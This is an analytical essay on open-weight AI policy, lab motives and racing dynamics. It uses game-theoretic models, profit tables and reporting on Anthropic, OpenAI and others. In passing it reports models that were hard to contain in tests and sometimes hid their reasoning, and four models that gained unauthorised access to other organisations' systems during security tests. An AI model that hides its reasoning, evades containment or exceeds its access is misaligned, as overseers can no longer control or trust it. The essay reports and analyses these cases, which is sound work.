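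Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face among the original signatories, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accepted that nobody can control weights after release, but said that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but called for targeted measures against unlawful copying of closed models.

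Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That was doubtful, because Meta had begun selling Muse Spark 1.1 two weeks earlier. OpenAI signed within a day and Google soon after, but Anthropic never did. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX.

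Anthropic replied on 27 July with *Our position on open-weights models*, written by Amodei. He said the company had "never advocated for a ban" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American labs from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

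Amodei agreed with the letter about access and competition, but disagreed that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he argued, an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years to develop. He wanted tests to settle such questions before release.

### Commercial interest or concern about misuse?

Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. All three of Anthropic's proposals could help its business. Controls on chips and distillation would slow its competitors, and testing takes a smaller share of a large company's revenue. A $10 million set of tests would take about 3% of Moonshot's annual revenue but less than 0.02% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. Many signatories of the open letter also have a commercial interest,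 because they sell chips, cloud services or products built on other companies' models.

The concern about misuse also deserves to be taken seriously. Amodei has argued for years that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, according to TNW. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, though it warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

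The most useful evidence comes from cases where safety and profit conflict. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with published results, and let the state sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Anthropic's choice would expose it to costs and lawsuits, which suggests that its concern about safety is more than a pretext. This evidence is not conclusive, because the same rules would burden smaller rivals more.

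The scope of the rules a lab requests also suggests its motive. A lab that mainly wanted protection from competition would try to restrict cheap models that take its routine work, whether or not they were dangerous. The rules Anthropic requests would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. If it later asked for a threshold low enough to cover harmless competitors, or still opposed an open model that had passed the tests, the commercial explanation would look much stronger.

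Labs could also publish the weights of old models that are no more capable than existing open ones. Doing so would add little danger, so a refusal would suggest commercial motives, such as protecting trade secrets. OpenAI has released the open-weight gpt-oss models alongside its closed ones, while Anthropic offers Claude only as a closed model. Records of each lab's private requests to officials would be better evidence of its motives, particularly if those requests went further than its public position.

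## Do short leads make developers less careful?

Short leads probably make developers less careful, because a lab with rivals close behind gives up more of its advantage when it stops to test. Quick imitation also makes being first less profitable, which should relieve some of the pressure to rush, but labs race for influence and faster research as well as sales. The evidence from their conduct is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have held back powerful models, yet Anthropic has dropped a promise to pause and doesn't intend to slow down alone.

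### What a lead buys

A lab that is six months ahead can spend two months on extra testing and still release its model four months before anyone else. A lab that is three weeks ahead would lose its lead if it spent the same two months.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this trade-off as a simple game. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e. The number e, which they call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

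Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader that takes precautions s, the follower must cut its own to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it accepts second place, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can take precautions up to Δ/e and still win. It has no reason to take fewer, because that would only make a disaster more likely.

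To put this in months, suppose full precautions would delay a project by a year, so that a six-month lead means Δ = 0.5. The chance of disaster is then:

| Leader's advantage | If losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | If losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 1 month | 92% | 83% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are drawn at random from between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing capabilities also adds to the danger. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the figures fall to 50% and 80%. Extra teams can make the race safer only if each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than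 risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against a large field.

These percentages are not forecasts. The game has a single race that ends in success or disaster, whereas real labs release new models every few months and can learn from small failures.

### When labs can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can see what the other does, so each may hold back for as long as its rival does.

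If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high enough, racing stops being stable and the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose profits grow by 20 percentage points a year more when both firms race than when both stand still, and safety knowledge advances at half of top speed. Keeping to that pace lowers their profit growth by 10 points, so both firms are better off holding back together if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year. A firm may still race at higher risks than that, because racing while its rival holds back would also win business from the rival.

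They conclude that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier conclusion about knowledge. Their assumptions seem closer to the situation of today's labs, which compete repeatedly and have stronger models than the ones they sell. The earlier conclusion still applies to a lab that learns its rival is about to release something and cuts its own tests short.

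### If being first pays less

The strongest reason to expect less racing is that imitation reduces the reward. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) argues that if cheaper developers can regularly overtake each advance, the race's rewards may be far smaller than investors expected.

For a commercial lab, e can stand for the gap between the winner's and runner-up's profits, as a share of the winner's. If the winner earns $10 billion and the runner-up $2 billion, e is 0.8. If the runner-up can copy quickly and earn $8 billion, e is 0.2. Quick copying reduces both the lead (Δ) and e, and the leader's precautions depend on which falls by the larger proportion. If a six-month lead shrinks to two months and e falls from 1 to 0.2, the leader's precautions rise from 50% to 83% of the full level. If e instead falls only to 0.8, they drop to 21%.

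Nobody has measured e for the frontier labs. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in a quarter when its models had lost ground, which suggests that falling behind for a few months is far from ruinous. But a lab has more reason to rush its next model if the old one loses value quickly.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much the prize might matter. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing to spend on making its models more capable. It accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard (for small values, roughly the probability of catastrophe) by at least

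Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3%. If a rule made all the labs slow down together, the threshold would be 0.25%, because no lab would lose ground to another.

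Halving π lowers the racing labs' threshold to 4.5%. In Gan's calculation, they then spend 8% of their computing on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing labs would spend exactly half their computing on research. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race, which price competition affects first.

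Cheap imitation may also add competitors. By the same formula, if the winner's prize halves but the number of labs rises from three to five, the threshold returns almost to its original value.

Copying would end the race in the extreme case where every lab published all its findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace they would choose together. Today's open-weight releases share far less. They mostly spread abilities that the leading labs had months earlier, while those labs keep their newest methods private.

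### Can caution sell?

When rival models are equally capable, a buyer may choose the one that makes fewer costly mistakes. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes this incentive in a model where developers divide the market in proportion to their speed, but a developer caught skipping precautions loses its customers for that round. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, the developer would win two thirds of the market against one careful rival, instead of half. Skipping them is then more profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below 25%, a threshold that rises somewhat if precautions are expensive.

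Businesses check their suppliers' security and notice when an agent deletes files or leaks data. They have much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, because most of the harm would fall on other people. They also can't easily tell how thorough such tests were. Competition for customers' trust should therefore improve reliability in ordinary work more than it reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

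Some customers prefer fewer restrictions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models much more cautious. She asked whether they would "rethink some of those guardrails" as they face Chinese open models that answer almost anything (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). A reputation for caution can also make political enemies, which Anthropic lists among the risks to its business (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, 2026).

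### Reasons to race that cheap models leave in place

Even if frontier models earned only a normal return, governments might want to have the best ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. The price of AI isn't part of this formula. If ψ is 1 and two countries each have a capability of 10 that grows by 2 a year, a country that pauses alone for a year reduces its security from 0 to −2.

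The paper concludes that both sides will cut safety to the minimum. That conclusion is too strong because the paper's measure of security leaves out the disaster itself. Fudenberg and Koh also show that a shared danger can sometimes restrain both sides. If both countries in the example paused, each would be as secure as before, but officials may not see it that way in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

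A lab that expects its next model to speed up research on the one after it has reason to hurry, even if customers will pay little for either. Staff may also believe that the world is safer if their own company leads, and that belief does not depend on what models sell for.

### What the labs have done

The clearest report of shortened testing is a Financial Times article from April 2025, which said that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside testers had to assess new models from months to days, and linked the change to competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. The wait between training and release may have shortened since GPT-4, but this is weaker evidence because labs also use that time to prepare products and find enough chips.

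Anthropic's safety policy used to include a promise to pause in some circumstances. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a new version on 24 February 2026 replaced that promise with non-binding goals, regular risk reports and some outside review. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the best direct evidence for the racing argument, because the company itself named competition as the reason.

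In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing capability work so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort. But as Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company won't slow down on its own. It will let evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry.

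That position makes sense if restraint by one lab mainly helps its rivals. But a lab that never wanted to slow down could say the same thing, so the statement is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if others agreed. Anthropic also concedes in its prospectus that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

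Anthropic still reviews each model before release and may delay it, restrict it or keep it from general use. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and another officer normally decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately. The board and the company's independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. Labs can make this argument more often when leads are short. If a rival is a month behind, a lab can truthfully say that its release adds only a month of extra danger, as can every other lab near the frontier.

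Some staff think these procedures are no longer enough to manage the danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Her more than two dozen sources described models that had been hard to contain in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning. They also described debates over whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public or stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

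OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so it is hard to know how common their view is. The report is also evidence against the simplest version of the racing argument, because both companies had unreleased models much stronger than the ones on sale, despite close competition.

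### What it costs to hold a model back

The earlier hypothetical model costs $10 billion to develop. It earns $2 billion a month in gross profit while it leads and $250 million a month once a rival has matched it, and it becomes obsolete a year after it is ready. The table shows how a three-month delay for testing affects its total gross profit.

| Rival arrives after | Released at once | Released three months late | Cost of the delay |
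|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | $17 billion | $11 billion | $6 billion |
| 4 months | $10 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| 1 month | $4.75 billion | $2.25 billion | $2.5 billion |

The delay costs the same whether the lead is eight months or four, but a lab with an eight-month lead still recovers its $10 billion, while one with a four-month lead goes from breaking even to losing $6 billion. With a one-month lead, the delay looks cheap only because there was little lead to lose. The lab would then spend two months selling an inferior model, and it might not win back the customers who left.

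Sharma suggests that boards should work out what a 90-day delay would do to the company before they approve a launch. Anthropic could easily survive one, since it has $131 billion in hand to cover about $17 billion in computing commitments over the 90 days, and it could keep selling its older models. A delay would be harder for a lab that relies on new investment, because investors might take it as a sign that the lab was falling behind.

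A model that the public can't use may still be valuable to its developer. It can write code, run experiments and help train smaller models for sale. Labs already use their best models internally before and after release, so these benefits don't depend on keeping a model private. Withholding it also prevents rivals from distilling it and frees chips that would have served customers. Mills describes a compromise in which labs would keep frontier models to themselves and sell outsiders products built with them, in fields such as science and mathematics.

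"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. If labs stop releasing their best models, outsiders will also know less about how far ahead those labs are, which by Fudenberg and Koh's argument makes mutual restraint harder.

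### What one careful lab can achieve

In Gan's model, if one of three labs cuts its research to the level that all three would choose together, the other two reduce theirs only partly, from 50% of their computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three labs made the full cut, the chance would fall to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves about 27% of the possible reduction.

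Open weights also limit how much a careful lab can do to prevent misuse. The lab can keep a dangerous model private, or sell it with safeguards and monitor its use, but within months another developer may release the weights of a model with similar abilities. Users can then remove that model's safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw the copies they've downloaded. This is already a concern in cybersecurity. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that open-weight models there trail the best closed ones by months and can do some of an attacker's work.

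A delay can still be useful. If an open-weight model will match a withheld one in six months, software companies have up to six months to use the withheld model to find and fix weaknesses in their software, as Anthropic's vetted partners have done. Withholding the model may also lengthen that period by preventing distillation. A delay helps less against biological threats, because defences against them are slow to develop.

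### Rules that bind everyone

A common rule removes much of the competitive disadvantage of caution. If every lab has to spend three months on tests, their order and the gaps between them stay the same. Labs also have a selfish reason to want such a rule. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates each team's average payoff in the game by Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams, enmity (e) at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, that payoff is one sixth if they race and one half if both take full precautions.

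A testing rule shortens a country's lead over developers the rule doesn't cover. If the United States required three months of testing and China didn't, a Chinese developer that had been six months behind the models on sale would be only three months behind. Extending the rule to foreign models sold in America would protect the American labs' business there, but people elsewhere could still download the weights. A country with a shorter lead therefore has less time for caution before it loses first place.

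Existing commitments don't limit how fast labs go. In late September 2026 six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan argues it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. Audits might make labs do more safety work, but in the model the labs then race harder. Raising safety research from 5% of computing to 25% lowers the modelled chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. If the labs also slowed down together, it would fall to 4%.

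An agreement among competitors to slow development may break competition law. Gan suggests that regulators could treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices.

Enforcement would be harder still, because a lab that secretly kept going would gain more if its rivals had stopped. Inspectors would need to see unreleased models and how each lab used its computing power. Anthropic has agreed to admit evaluators, which is a start, but it can't learn from them what its competitors are doing unless those competitors admit them too.
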